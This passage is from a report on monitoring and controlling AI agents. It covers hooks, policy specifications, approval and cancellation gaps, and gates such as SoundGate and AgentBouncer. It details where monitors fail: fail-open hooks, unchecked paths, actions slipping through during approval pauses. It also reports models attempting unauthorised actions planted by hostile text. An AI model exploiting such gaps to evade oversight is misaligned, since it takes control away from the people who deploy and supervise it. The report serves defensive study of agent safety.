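Since the same harness can run different models, a monitor may also need to know which one it is watching. Claude Code doesn't include the model's name in the record it sends to hooks before each tool call. Only the hook at the start of a session can receive a `model` field, and Claude Code sometimes leaves it out.

Version 2.1.251 added two more events, one before and one after a switch between models. A handler for the first can block a switch requested by a user or another program. A handler for the second also runs after changes that Claude Code makes on its own, such as an automatic fallback or restoring the model from an earlier session, but it can't prevent them. A handler can therefore keep track of the current model.

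This method misses temporary fallbacks. Claude Code can use a model from a fallback list for one turn, and it runs neither event because the session's chosen model hasn't changed. The handler's note would then name the wrong model. For helper agents, a PostToolUse hook can receive a list of the models used, but only after the helper has finished and only if the model changed during the run.

These events help the shop decide when to retest its policy. The shop can block a requested switch to an untested model, but it can't use the same hook to block every fallback.

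### Fixed code or another model

Anthropic says in its guide that hooks give users "deterministic control", meaning that certain actions always happen whether or not the model chooses them. This description fits a handler made of fixed code if the handler runs and receives the right information. Prompt and agent handlers are less predictable because a language model makes the decision.

A prompt handler sends the record and an instruction to a Claude model, which answers yes or no and gives a reason if the answer is no. An agent handler can investigate for up to 50 turns before it answers. The two can suit different checks, even within the same task.

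Suppose a programmer wants the agent to finish only when a project's tests pass. Anthropic documents a command handler that runs the tests and returns exit code 2 if any fail, and an agent handler that is told to run the tests and check the results. The command handler is the better choice here because the tests already give a definite answer, which a second model could misread.

Another of Anthropic's examples uses a model to check whether the agent has completed everything the user requested and whether any errors remain. Ordinary code can't check this in general, just as it can't tell whether the shop's email answers the customer's question. A model might be able to, but it could also make the same mistake as the agent, especially if the agent runs on a similar model.

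Model-based handlers also have fewer ways to respond. They can't rewrite a tool call's arguments or ask the user to approve the call. If a prompt handler rejects a call, Claude Code ends the turn by default, whereas a command handler's denial normally lets the model try again. The `continueOnBlock` setting lets the model try again after a prompt handler's rejection too. For the separate permission-request event, a prompt handler's refusal has no effect, and Claude Code skips agent handlers.

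Failures are also harder to control, since `onFailure` is available only for command and HTTP handlers. The shop could instead write a command handler that calls a model and returns exit code 2 unless it gets a clear approval. With `onFailure` set to `block`, a crash or time-out would also stop the email. This makes failure handling predictable, though the model's judgement may still be wrong. Anthropic describes agent handlers as experimental and recommends command handlers for production.

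Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed code with a model in another way. A model called the classifier reviews actions that might otherwise need a person's approval. The classifier never receives the results of tool calls, which presumably reduces its exposure to hostile text in files and web pages. It may therefore lack facts it needs, such as whether a database query used real customer data or a test copy.

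A PostToolUse hook can supply such a fact in a note. The notes for one call can total at most 2,000 characters. When the hook comes from a settings file, the classifier treats the note as unverified and checks any claim that the user approved something against the user's own messages. Anthropic warns against copying untrusted tool output into these notes, because the classifier would then treat that output as information from the application.

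## One policy for many agents: the Agent Control Specification

A hook handler written for Claude Code works only with Claude Code. If the shop moved its email agent to another framework, a programmer would have to rewrite the rule about recipients with different events and field names. In June 2026, Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which is meant to let an organisation write such a rule once. ACS is part of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source tools for controlling agents.

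Companies already had policy engines such as Open Policy Agent, which decide whether a given user or program may use a given resource. Microsoft argues that these engines don't represent an agent's loop, so they don't determine when to check an agent or what information the check needs. ACS specifies when the host (the harness or application that runs the agent) must check the rules, what information the rules receive, and what the result means. The rules stay in an existing policy language, usually Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent.

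### What the policy receives

The central piece of ACS is a manifest, a file that lists the policies, the tools, and the points at which the host consults a policy. There are eight possible points:

| Point | What the policy can check |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | The agent's configuration, before it begins |
| `input` | The customer's email, before the model receives it |
| `pre_model_call` | Everything the host is about to send to the model |
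| `post_model_call` | The model's response, before the host acts on it |
| `pre_tool_call` | A tool's name and arguments, before it runs |
| `post_tool_call` | The tool's result, before it reaches the model |
| `output` | The final response, before it leaves the agent |
| `agent_shutdown` | A summary of the session, for logging and audit |

The policy's input has the same five main fields at every point, although the last one appears only when a tool is involved:

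- `intervention_point` identifies which of the eight points the agent has reached.
- `policy_target` contains the item under evaluation, with its kind, its location in the host's data, and its value. For the shop's email tool, the value is the recipient and the text.
- `snapshot` contains whatever else the host supplies, such as the user's role, earlier tool calls, or whether a person has approved the action.
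- `annotations` contains evidence that ACS collected before running the policy.
- `tool` contains the tool's name, its security labels and its clearance, which indicates how sensitive the information sent to it may be.

Components called annotators provide the evidence. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, an annotator can be a classifier, a language model acting as a judge, or an outside service. The manifest determines which annotators run at each point and which part of the input each receives. For example, the shop could use a classifier to estimate whether an email contains payroll data, and a Rego rule could deny any email that scores above 0.8.

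This arrangement keeps the uncertain judgement separate from the fixed rule. Microsoft can call ACS deterministic only in the sense that the same manifest, snapshot and annotator outputs always produce the same verdict. A language model may still score the same email differently from one run to the next. If the shop replaces the classifier, it may have to choose a new threshold even though the format of the score hasn't changed.

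The original version has four verdicts. With `allow`, the host may proceed. With `warn`, it may proceed but should record or display a warning. With `deny`, it must block the action, and with `escalate`, it must send the action to a person or system for approval. A policy could also attach an "effect", such as removing a card number from the text. A fifth verdict, `transform`, replaces these effects in the version that Microsoft has since built into release 5.0 of its toolkit. Both versions use the number 0.3.1-beta in their manifests, so a programmer can't tell from that number alone which verdicts a policy may return.

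ACS is fail-closed. If it can't read the manifest, find a required value or run the policy, it returns `deny` with a reason reserved for runtime errors. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* also requires the host to block an escalated action if there is nowhere to send it for approval. These rules cover failures inside ACS, but not a host that never calls ACS or ignores its verdict.

### One manifest in Python and Node

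Microsoft's published example is an email agent that must not write to outside recipients. The manifest connects a policy called `email_policy` to `pre_tool_call`. It also tells ACS where to find the tool's name and arguments, and lists the tool `send_email` with an "internal" clearance. The check works as follows:

1. The host loads the manifest.
2. Before running the mail tool, the host gives ACS a snapshot containing the requested call, with an outside address in the `to` field.
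3. ACS extracts the tool's name and arguments, looks up the tool in the manifest, and builds the policy's input.
4. The Rego policy reads the recipient and returns `deny`.
5. The host does not run the tool.

A Python program and a Node program (JavaScript running outside a browser) use the same manifest and snapshot, and both get `deny`. This is useful to a company that works in several languages, but unsurprising because both programs call the same compiled core and evaluate the same Rego files. The example also leaves out the harder part of portability because its snapshot is typed by hand. In a real agent, separate code for each framework has to assemble the snapshot.

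The rule's wording may not work in other frameworks either. ACS standardises the fields around a tool call but not the arguments inside it. If another framework's mail tool uses `recipients` instead of `to`, a rule that checks `to` won't match.

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* prints a complete policy for a similar agent, in Python only. Its default verdict is `allow`, and it denies messages to addresses that end in `@example.net`, so a message to any other outside company would pass. That is fine for a tutorial, but it shows that a fail-closed monitor can still run a permissive policy. ACS denies a call when it can't evaluate the policy, but when the policy runs and no rule matches, ACS returns the default that the policy's author chose. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's advice, the shop would list the recipients it permits and deny the rest.

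A second rule in the tutorial removes tracking codes from messages. If a message contains a code and also has a forbidden recipient, both rules match and produce different verdicts, which Rego treats as an error. ACS should then deny the message, which is the right outcome, but the log would show a runtime error instead of a forbidden recipient.

### When the host leaves something out

ACS keeps no memory of the session that could influence a later verdict. The formal definition of a monitor has two functions, and ACS supplies only the one that decides. The host stores the state, updates it, and sends the relevant parts in each snapshot.

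Microsoft motivates ACS with the example of a credential for the chat service Slack, which is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Suppose the shop's agent reads the payroll file and then tries to post a message in a chat that includes an outside contractor.

After the agent reads the file, the host calls ACS at `post_tool_call`. The verdict can include a label for the result, here "confidential", and the host can store that label with the data. When the agent asks to post the message, the host should include the label in the new snapshot's list of sources. The policy can then compare the label with the chat tool's clearance.

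The outcome depends on what the host sends and on how the shop wrote its policy. In the table below, the first policy denies the message if it finds the label "confidential" and otherwise allows it. The second allows the message only if there is a list of labels and "confidential" isn't on it.

| Labels in the snapshot | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| "confidential" | Deny | Deny |
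| No list at all | Allow | Deny |
| An empty list | Allow | Allow |

A careful policy author can deal with a missing list, but an empty list is worse. The host sends an empty list when the agent has read nothing confidential, and might also send one by mistake if a programmer forgot to store labels from one of the file tools. ACS receives identical input in both cases, so no policy can distinguish them. Fail-closed handling doesn't help because ACS detects no failure. The shop may also struggle to find the mistake afterwards, since ACS's logs leave out tool arguments and model output by default to protect private data.

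Because the state is kept outside ACS, the shop can save a snapshot, change the policy, and check whether the verdict changes. Several servers can share the work without sharing session data, and restarting ACS loses nothing. But something still has to keep the history. Tether does it by observing the system calls that programs make, so it doesn't depend on the harness to report which files they read. With ACS, each framework's adapter or application has to do the tracking, so one policy for ten frameworks may depend on ten separate pieces of code. This hardly matters for a rule about recipients, which needs only the current call, but tracking is most of the work of enforcing a rule about where confidential data may go.

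### AARTS

The security company Gen Digital had met the same problem while building a monitor for several agent platforms. Křoustek (2026) reports in *Introducing AARTS* that the same action was visible on one platform and invisible on another. For example, a model sometimes invents the name of a software package, and criminals publish malicious packages under such names. To catch the installation of such a package, a monitor needs information on the package's name, its source, and whether the user asked for it. One platform supplied all of this, another supplied only the text of the command, and a third didn't report the event.

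Gen published the AI Agent Runtime Safety Standard (AARTS) as a draft in March 2026. In AARTS, the host runs the agent, an adapter translates the host's events into a common format, and a security engine returns `allow`, `deny` or `ask`. The adapter also translates tool names, so "terminal" in Cursor and "bash" in Claude Code both become "shell". ACS leaves tool names as the host supplies them.

AARTS has 19 hook points, compared with eight in ACS. The additional ones include loading a plugin, connecting to an MCP server, and reading or writing the agent's long-term memory. Hosts can adopt the standard at three levels. The lowest requires hooks only at the start of a session and before tool calls that run shell commands, write files or make web requests, so a host could meet it without reporting the shop's emails. The second level requires the host to report where a tool call came from, which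 supplies some of the information about authority that hook records often lack.

The two specifications handle engine failure differently. If an AARTS engine crashes or takes too long, the host must allow the action and log the problem. Křoustek considers this the right default for programmers' tools, where delays matter, but lists its use in large companies as an open issue. In the companion article *Leading the Way for AI Agent Safety*, Corrons (2026) calls the choice intentional and stresses that security software should be predictable.

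When an agent runs unattended and nobody is available to answer an engine's `ask`, AARTS turns it into `deny`. Under the rule, an email is therefore blocked if the engine is uncertain about it, but oddly goes through if the engine has crashed.

### Similar hooks with different powers

Meanwhile, coding agents have developed similar hooks without any standard. Vaughan, in *The Agent Hook Convergence*, compares Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Kiro and OpenCode. All five can call outside code before and after a tool runs. Four of them pass that code a JSON record and read its exit code, while OpenCode uses TypeScript plugins. The change was quick. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (February 2026) lists hook configuration files for Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor and Gemini but none for Codex. A few months later, Vaughan counts ten hook events in Codex.

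Vaughan thinks fewer than twenty lines of code could reconcile the record formats of four of these agents, which seems plausible for the field names. But in his comparison table, published on a personal blog, he lists seven events for Claude Code and says it doesn't use exit code 2 for blocking. Both claims conflict with Anthropic's current reference, so a translation layer based on the table could be wrong from the start.

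Matching the formats also doesn't give the hooks the same powers. agentseam, an open-source library that runs one handler in many coding agents, includes a matrix of what each product permits. These are some of its entries for the event before a tool call, with Claude Code's ability to ask a person added from Anthropic's documentation:

| Product | What a hook can do before a tool call |
|---|---|
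| Claude Code | Block the call, ask a person, or rewrite the arguments |
| Cursor | Block or rewrite, with an option to block if the hook fails |
| Factory Droid, Cline | Block only, so requests to ask or rewrite become blocks |
| Windsurf | Block only, with no event for writing files |
| Aider, Zed | Nothing, because there are no hooks |

The full matrix has 351 combinations of 27 agents and 13 events. agentseam grades none of them "enforced", meaning the agent blocks the action even when the hook fails. Two are "enforceable", meaning a user can turn on that behaviour. In another 46, the hook can block the action, but the agent continues if the hook fails. In 74, the hook can only observe. The remaining 229 are graded "none", but they include agents for which nobody has yet written an adapter, so the actual gap is smaller.

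The evidence behind the grades is also uneven. Of the 17 agents whose tool calls agentseam can block, its developers have run only four, three of them partially. The other ratings rely mostly on vendors' documentation. Claude Code's grade looks too low, since its `onFailure` setting appears to meet the definition of "enforceable".

A monitor can also give up a capability that the host offers. OpenAgentLock, another tool that works across agents, sends Cursor an explicit "allow" when OpenAgentLock's background program is unreachable. Cursor then counts the hook as successful, so an option to block on failure would presumably have no effect. OpenAgentLock also shows no notice, because Cursor has no suitable place to display one outside the model's input.

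### Portability and the weakest host

A policy that must work on every host can use only what all of them support. The products in the table that have hooks share only the ability to allow or block a tool call, and the full set of products has no such ability in common. Someone who writes rules for several hosts therefore has to decide what happens when a host can't carry out a verdict.

One answer is to substitute a stricter verdict. agentseam turns a rewrite into a request for approval where the agent can't rewrite, and turns a request for approval into a block where there is nobody to ask. This keeps the shop safe but is less convenient, since an agent that should have removed one account number from an email may not send the email at all. Substitution is impossible where the host has no hook.

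Another option is to refuse the translation. VS Code's settings can withhold automatic approval from a command, but they can't forbid it outright, because a person may still approve it. When a user asks agentseam for a rule that forbids a command, it reports that VS Code can't express the rule and exits with an error. This seems better than writing a weaker rule under the same name, because the user learns of the problem before relying on the policy.

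Standards can also divide hosts into grades, as AARTS does. The Agent Control Standard, a separate project with the same initials as the Agent Control Specification, has a small mandatory core and optional profiles, according to Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* places the project within the OWASP GenAI Security Project. Grades let a capable host offer more, but a buyer then learns very little from "supports the standard" without the level or the list of profiles.

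Microsoft's ACS keeps the eight points the same across frameworks and connects them to whatever each framework already exposes. It has no dedicated point for an agent loading a plugin or writing to its memory, so a policy can check these events only if the host presents them as something else, such as a tool call. The short list should be easier to keep stable than LSM's hundreds of hooks, for the reasons Parnas gave. The snapshot makes up for some of the lost detail because a host can put anything in it. But a policy that relies on one host's extra fields isn't portable, even if its manifest loads without errors everywhere.

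### The cost of checking every call

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) describes a monitor shared by 14 frameworks, nine in Python, four in JavaScript and one in Go. It modifies the libraries through which programs call language models. When a model's response contains a tool call, the modified library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server and waits for a decision. The server extracts the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns, applies the organisation's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review.

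Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 calls and found a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 99% of calls taking no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. But they tested their own system, and they ran it on a local server. A distant server would add network time, and a language model used as a judge would add far more.

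The monitor wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), which could matter more than the delay. If errors were independent, an agent that made 100 calls in a task would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. But all six errors in the test came from the same kind of database query, so the shop might see no false alarms or many, depending on how its agent searches for orders. The monitor blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues put together themselves, but they acknowledge that it may miss new kinds.

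### Adoption

Microsoft's documentation describes ACS as a public preview whose details may change. It includes endorsements from partners such as CrewAI, IBM and KPMG. KPMG mentions its experience in a private preview, but none of the partners gives figures for how many agents use ACS or how often it blocks something. No independent test of ACS appears to have been published by early October 2026. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit Assess*, a consultancy's review of the wider toolkit, advises companies to wait for stable packages and the project's planned move to a foundation before committing to the toolkit in production. Rubinlake expects most teams to have more trouble deciding who owns the policy files than running the software that enforces them.

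Other critics focus on where the check runs. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival system, objects that the toolkit's policy engine is a library in the same process as the agent, so any other code in that process could in principle bypass it. Aviatrix, which sells network firewalls and supports ACS, argues in *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* that a framework of this kind can't guarantee that every agent in an organisation loads the policy.

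## Whether hooks catch every action

Aviatrix's objection was about agents that never load a policy. An agent that has loaded one can still act unchecked if the harness starts an action before the verdict arrives, or if a tool does something that no hook reports. Either gap violates Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement of complete mediation. Several researchers tested agent software for such gaps in 2026.

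### What an approval or a cancellation should guarantee

Most agent frameworks, the libraries that supply a ready-made harness, let a programmer require a person's approval for an action, cancel a run, or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, asked whether these controls do what their names suggest, and took them to imply four guarantees:

- While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
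- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, no action takes effect twice.
- After the framework reports a cancellation or a time-out, the run has no further effects.

No framework promises all these guarantees in a formal specification. Khan inferred them from the controls' names, the documentation and common advice to programmers. For example, the documentation for LangGraph, a popular framework, describes pausing the whole graph of steps, not just one branch. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say whether a given gap is a bug or a design choice.

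The tests used short scripted programs with no language model, so the results did not depend on what a model proposed. Each program logged the moment when an action would become irreversible, such as when it handed an email over for delivery. Khan fixed the definition of a violation before running each test.

| Framework | Another action takes effect during an approval pause | Finished action repeats after resuming | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a reported time-out |
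|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval control before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but the report comes late |

None of the six frameworks met the whole contract. CrewAI collects a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no approval pause to test. LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning and repeats anything the step did before the pause, while three of the other frameworks record finished work.

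Whether cancellation worked depended on details a policy's author would probably never check. In three of the Python frameworks, Khan could cleanly cancel a tool written as an asynchronous function, but the same tool kept running if it ran in a separate thread. In LangGraph.js, even the asynchronous version kept running. OpenAI's kit avoids one of the time-out problems by rejecting time limits on tools it can't interrupt, so at least some of these gaps are avoidable.

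### Several actions in one turn

A model can request several tool calls in one turn, and a harness runs them in parallel to save time. Suppose the shop's agent requests an €80 refund, which needs the owner's approval, and in the same turn requests an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. In the five frameworks with an approval control, the approval request pauses only its own branch, so the email goes out while the owner is still deciding. If the owner refuses, the customer has already been told to expect a refund that won't come.

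"Stop" is ambiguous here because it could apply to the refund alone or to everything in the turn. Pausing everything would be pointless if the other call only looked up an order, but the owner would want it if the other call was the email.

Khan tested 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as an approval request took effect during the pause for approval. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 actions scheduled for later steps on other branches. A faster reply from the owner wouldn't stop the same-step actions, because they finish before the framework is ready to receive an answer.

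Khan also proves that if calls in one step can take effect independently, and an approval request suspends only its own call, then either the harness makes the other calls' effects wait, some of those effects happen during the pause, or a separate check at the point of action holds them until the decision.

Yu (2026), in *Metis*, describes a harness that settles every pending approval in a batch before any action in the batch begins. This rule controls only the order, so refusing one action doesn't necessarily stop the others. If the owner refused a refund, for example, the harness would return an error for that call, but an email in the same batch that needed no approval could still go out afterwards.

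Temporal is an engine that records each step of a long-running program so that the program can resume after a crash. In Khan's tests, it prevented repeated actions but let the neighbouring action through during the pause. Nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that it would block that action.

### How often models create the problem

The gap shown in the framework tests does no harm unless a model requests such a combination. Khan measured how often models requested a consequential action and a lookup in the same turn. He wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and ran each task 100 times per model. The prompts did not mention doing things at the same time.

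GPT-4o combined the calls in 14% of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in none. The rates varied widely between tasks. On one clean-up task, the rate was 75% for GPT-4o and 90% for Llama. It also depended on how Khan accessed the model. Llama almost never combined the calls through one intermediary service, but did so in 8% of runs through another provider. Newer models have since surpassed all five and may behave differently.

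Khan then connected live models to LangGraph on the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect during the approval pause. This happened every time a model combined the calls, which is unsurprising because the test graph put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches, so the useful figure is how often the models combined them.

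The problem was rarer on tasks that Khan didn't write. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information first and then took one action at a time. They requested a consequential action in 71 of the 431 turns with tool calls, never alongside a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions in nine of its 52 such turns, while Claude never requested more than one per turn.

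Whether a model requests consequential actions together seems to depend more on the task than on any general caution in the model. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each required two consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and it requested both steps together in all 500 runs. The shop's refund and email are another such pair. Jobs like this are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions.

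Khan also found 13 public reports of stop controls failing. They covered repeated actions, failed cancellations and muddled handling of several approvals at once, but none described an action taking effect while someone was deciding. An owner might not notice such a failure, or might blame the tool, so the absence of reports is weak evidence about whether it happens.

### A gate outside the framework

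Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs outside the framework. A wrapper around each tool, 22 lines long in Python, submits every action before performing it. The submission contains an identifier for the run, a key for the action, and a flag for whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then answers as follows:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released an action with the same run and key, it refuses the new one as a duplicate.
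3. If a person has already rejected the action, it refuses it again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. In 20 τ-bench conversations, it released all 20 of the agent's legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. SoundGate is fail-closed, meaning that a wrapper that can't reach it doesn't perform the action.

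SoundGate resolves the ambiguity of "stop" by applying it to one action at a time. It holds only the actions the shop has marked as needing approval, so the email about the refund would still go out unless the shop had marked emails too. If the shop had marked both, the owner would decide on each separately, and refusing the refund would not stop the email. Cancelling the run would drop both.

The shop also has to choose the keys. If it uses one key per order, SoundGate will block an accidental second refund, but it will also block a legitimate one. If the harness generates a new key for every attempt, SoundGate can't detect repeats.

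The guarantee covers only tools that use the wrapper. If a programmer forgets to wrap one, its actions go ahead unchecked and nobody gets an error. Khan therefore also used Linux's own controls to block a tool's network traffic to anywhere except SoundGate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to contact an outside service. A real deployment would still need a permitted route for sending approved emails. Similar controls can restrict writing to files and communication between programs, but the shop has to set them up separately.

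Khan's unusually thorough checks of SoundGate's decision logic combined mathematical proofs about a model of it with millions of test operations comparing the model with the code. They found two bugs that ordinary testing had missed, including one that could have released the same action twice. But the proofs assume that every tool submits its actions to SoundGate, and the tests don't show that this is true. SoundGate also can't recall an action it has released. For example, if a payment service authorises a charge and collects it later, rejecting the collection doesn't cancel the authorisation.

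### Offering a tool and authorising a call

SoundGate can hold a refund until someone decides, but it has no rule about the amount or the account. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for such rules in three widely used packages: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

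The audit distinguishes between offering a tool and authorising a particular call. A harness offers the refund tool by including it in the model's list of tools. Authorising a call means deciding that this refund, of this amount, to this account, may go ahead, which a format check doesn't do.

All three packages let a programmer choose which tools to offer, but by default none of them blocks a call whose values violate a policy. LangChain can run outside code around a tool call, but that code cannot block the call through the value it returns. Stripe's toolkit can restrict the types of operation and the powers of the access key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic calls the result a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone else induces to misuse its legitimate powers.

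These findings come from reading particular versions of the public source code, and they describe default behavior. A programmer can add an approval step or another check, and Stripe may run further checks on its servers. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the packages. The audit does mean that the shop won't get a refund policy just by installing a framework.

A related test of 27 models suggests that the missing check matters. When hostile text presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task, cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average and leading models in 18.9%. Rates varied widely within each group. The tools were harmless imitations, so these figures measure attempts, not successful thefts.

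Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, uses fixed code to check each call. It refuses tools that aren't in the policy, values outside an approved list, amounts over a ceiling, and actions that lack a required key to prevent repetition. It also refuses a call if the check itself causes an error. In tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared unauthorised calls and all 29 attempts by a model that received the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. The tests also exposed a mistake in how an earlier version handled invalid amounts, which Mellafe Zuvic fixed.

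The monitor's policy has to come from somewhere the agent can't influence. This is simple for a business that always pays into the same account, since the owner can write the account number into a file. A shop's refunds go to a different customer each time, so its monitor would have to look up each order and compare the customer's account with the one being paid. The agent must not be able to edit the order records that authorise its refunds.

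### Several routes to the same effect

A harness can check values carefully on one route and leave another unchecked. Yu draws this lesson from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji and colleagues' stress test of Claude Code's auto mode. In Yu's summary, an agent can complete its task while individual actions exceed what the user authorised, so the success rate is a poor measure of the gate. The study also found a coverage problem, because an agent can produce the same effect through tools that are subject to different checks.

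*Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that certain file operations inside the working folder skip Claude Code's auto mode classifier because Claude Code already allows them. This saves time and is reasonable when an agent is editing a program, since edits are its job and the programmer can usually undo them. It would be less suitable for the shop if the order records were in the same folder.

The boundary now affects more people because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283. A user who has never chosen a permission mode may therefore rely on the classifier without knowing which actions it reviews. The shop can add its own check at PreToolUse, which also runs before file edits, as long as it handles the hook failures that let calls continue.

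Yu tried to avoid uneven coverage in Metis by sending every registered tool through one permission gate. A small test gave the gate one permitted and one forbidden change on each of five routes, including the built-in file tool, the shell and tools connected through MCP, and the gate decided all ten cases correctly. Because the test didn't carry out any of the changes, it showed that the gate's decisions were consistent across those routes but didn't show whether a tool does only what it declares.

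### One file deletion at two levels

A tool can do more than its description covers. One example in *AgentBouncer* by Joos and Pradel (2026) is a tool described as checking whether a software patch is well formed. It does check the patch, but it also deletes a system file that holds group passwords.

If applying a patch deletes a file, a monitor at the tool layer receives the tool's name, its description and the path of the patch, which show the stated purpose of the call but not the deletion. A monitor at the operating-system layer receives the system call that deletes the file, whichever program makes it, but not the reason for it. The calls to delete an old temporary file and a shop's only copy of an order differ only in the path, and neither call shows whether the owner asked for the deletion.

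Joos and Pradel ran the example against several defences:

| Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules about tool calls | The tool deleted the file, and the rules refused seven harmless calls |
| Two defences that review prompts and tool calls | Both allowed the call, and the tool deleted the file |
| A stricter filter on tool calls | It refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the bad tool and couldn't finish its task |
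| A monitor that reacts to system events | It recognised the deletion and stopped the program, but the file had already gone |
| AgentBouncer | It denied the deletion, and the agent finished its task |

AgentBouncer combines the two kinds of information. Before each tool runs, the harness gives it the user's task, the tool's description and arguments, and the model's reason for the call. AgentBouncer then intercepts the tool's system calls before the kernel carries them out. It checks each one against earlier decisions on the same request, ready-made rules, and earlier approvals that cover a whole folder. If none applies, it uses a language model to assess how necessary the operation is for the task and how safe it is. The less necessary the operation seems, the more confident the model must be that it is safe.

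If AgentBouncer denies a system call, the tool receives an ordinary permission error and can often continue with the rest of its work. The agent then receives a note about what AgentBouncer blocked. A tool-level monitor would have to block the whole patch check to prevent the deletion.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks, which combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing them: hostile instructions, malicious tools, harmful scripts already on the machine, and harmful code in the project itself. Without a defence, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded. With AgentBouncer, 36 (10.59%) did. On the same programming tasks without attacks, the agent succeeded 72.94% of the time with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, so the checks did not visibly reduce its success rate, although they caused 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail.

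AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 in model fees to each task. That is acceptable for a programming job that runs unattended, but a customer waiting in a chat might notice it. The closest existing system that also watches events while tools run added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost. Only one of the six rival defences stopped a similar share of attacks, and its task success rate was 71.76 percentage points lower than AgentBouncer's.

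The 36 successful attacks were presumably due more to wrong verdicts than to missing hooks, since the design sends every relevant system call through the check. Like other monitors built on a language model, AgentBouncer doesn't meet Anderson's size condition. It also reuses its verdicts for the rest of a run to save time. Saltzer and Schroeder's caution about remembered answers applies here, because a later tool call may access the same file for a different purpose.

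Moving the check to a lower level doesn't catch every effect either. If the shop keeps its orders with an online service, the shop's machine deletes an order by sending a network request, without deleting any file of its own. AgentBouncer passes network requests through a proxy for this reason, but judging them requires some understanding of the online service. A tool-level hook that receives "delete order 1182" may be more useful there.

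### Counting the paths

A claim of complete mediation needs a list of the paths by which an agent can affect anything. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) puts the check for tool calls inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system, so that the agent's own code can't alter it. The first version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths passed through the check. Son later rebuilt the test, found that 43 of 59 paths passed through the check, and withdrew the claim.

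| Type of path | Total | Checked | Unchecked, with no protected resource at stake | Unchecked, but reaches a resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to the agent's sandboxed code | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Tools registered through MCP | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Ten of the 16 unchecked paths only read descriptive information or perform operations that touch nothing protected. The other six store or fetch data, or send or receive messages, and Son plans to add checks to them later. Coverage is therefore 73% of all paths, or 88% of the 49 that remain when those ten are excluded. It would be 100% if only MCP tools were counted, so the percentage means little without a list of the paths it covers.

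The list is also limited to direct calls from an agent to the system. It leaves out, among other things, faults in the kernel and in the sandbox that confines the agent's code. It counts paths, not how often agents use them, so 88% coverage doesn't mean that the check receives 88% of harmful actions. An agent might send all its messages along one unchecked path. For approval pauses, Khan used random workflows to show where the gap is and τ-bench turns to show how often models reach it.

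Even when a hook checks a call, the verdict can be wrong. On 101 test calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full system caught 30 of 37 dangerous calls and wrongly flagged 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the language model that rates each call as safe or dangerous, the remaining rules caught only 10 of the 37. The model takes about a third of a second per call, and if the model is unavailable, the system refuses every tool call.

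The shop could make its own one-page table, with a row for each way its agent can send a message, change a record or move money, and a column for the hook that checks it. There would be rows for the mail tool, the shell, which might also be able to send mail, and any online service the agent can reach. As with the Linux hooks, the owner would have to recheck the table whenever somebody added a tool or upgraded the harness.

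## Contracts on the order of actions

Even when a hook catches every action, the right verdict may depend on what the agent did earlier, as with the two identical uploads in the Tether example. Many written procedures work this way because they require one step before another, limit how often something may happen, or call for a follow-up.

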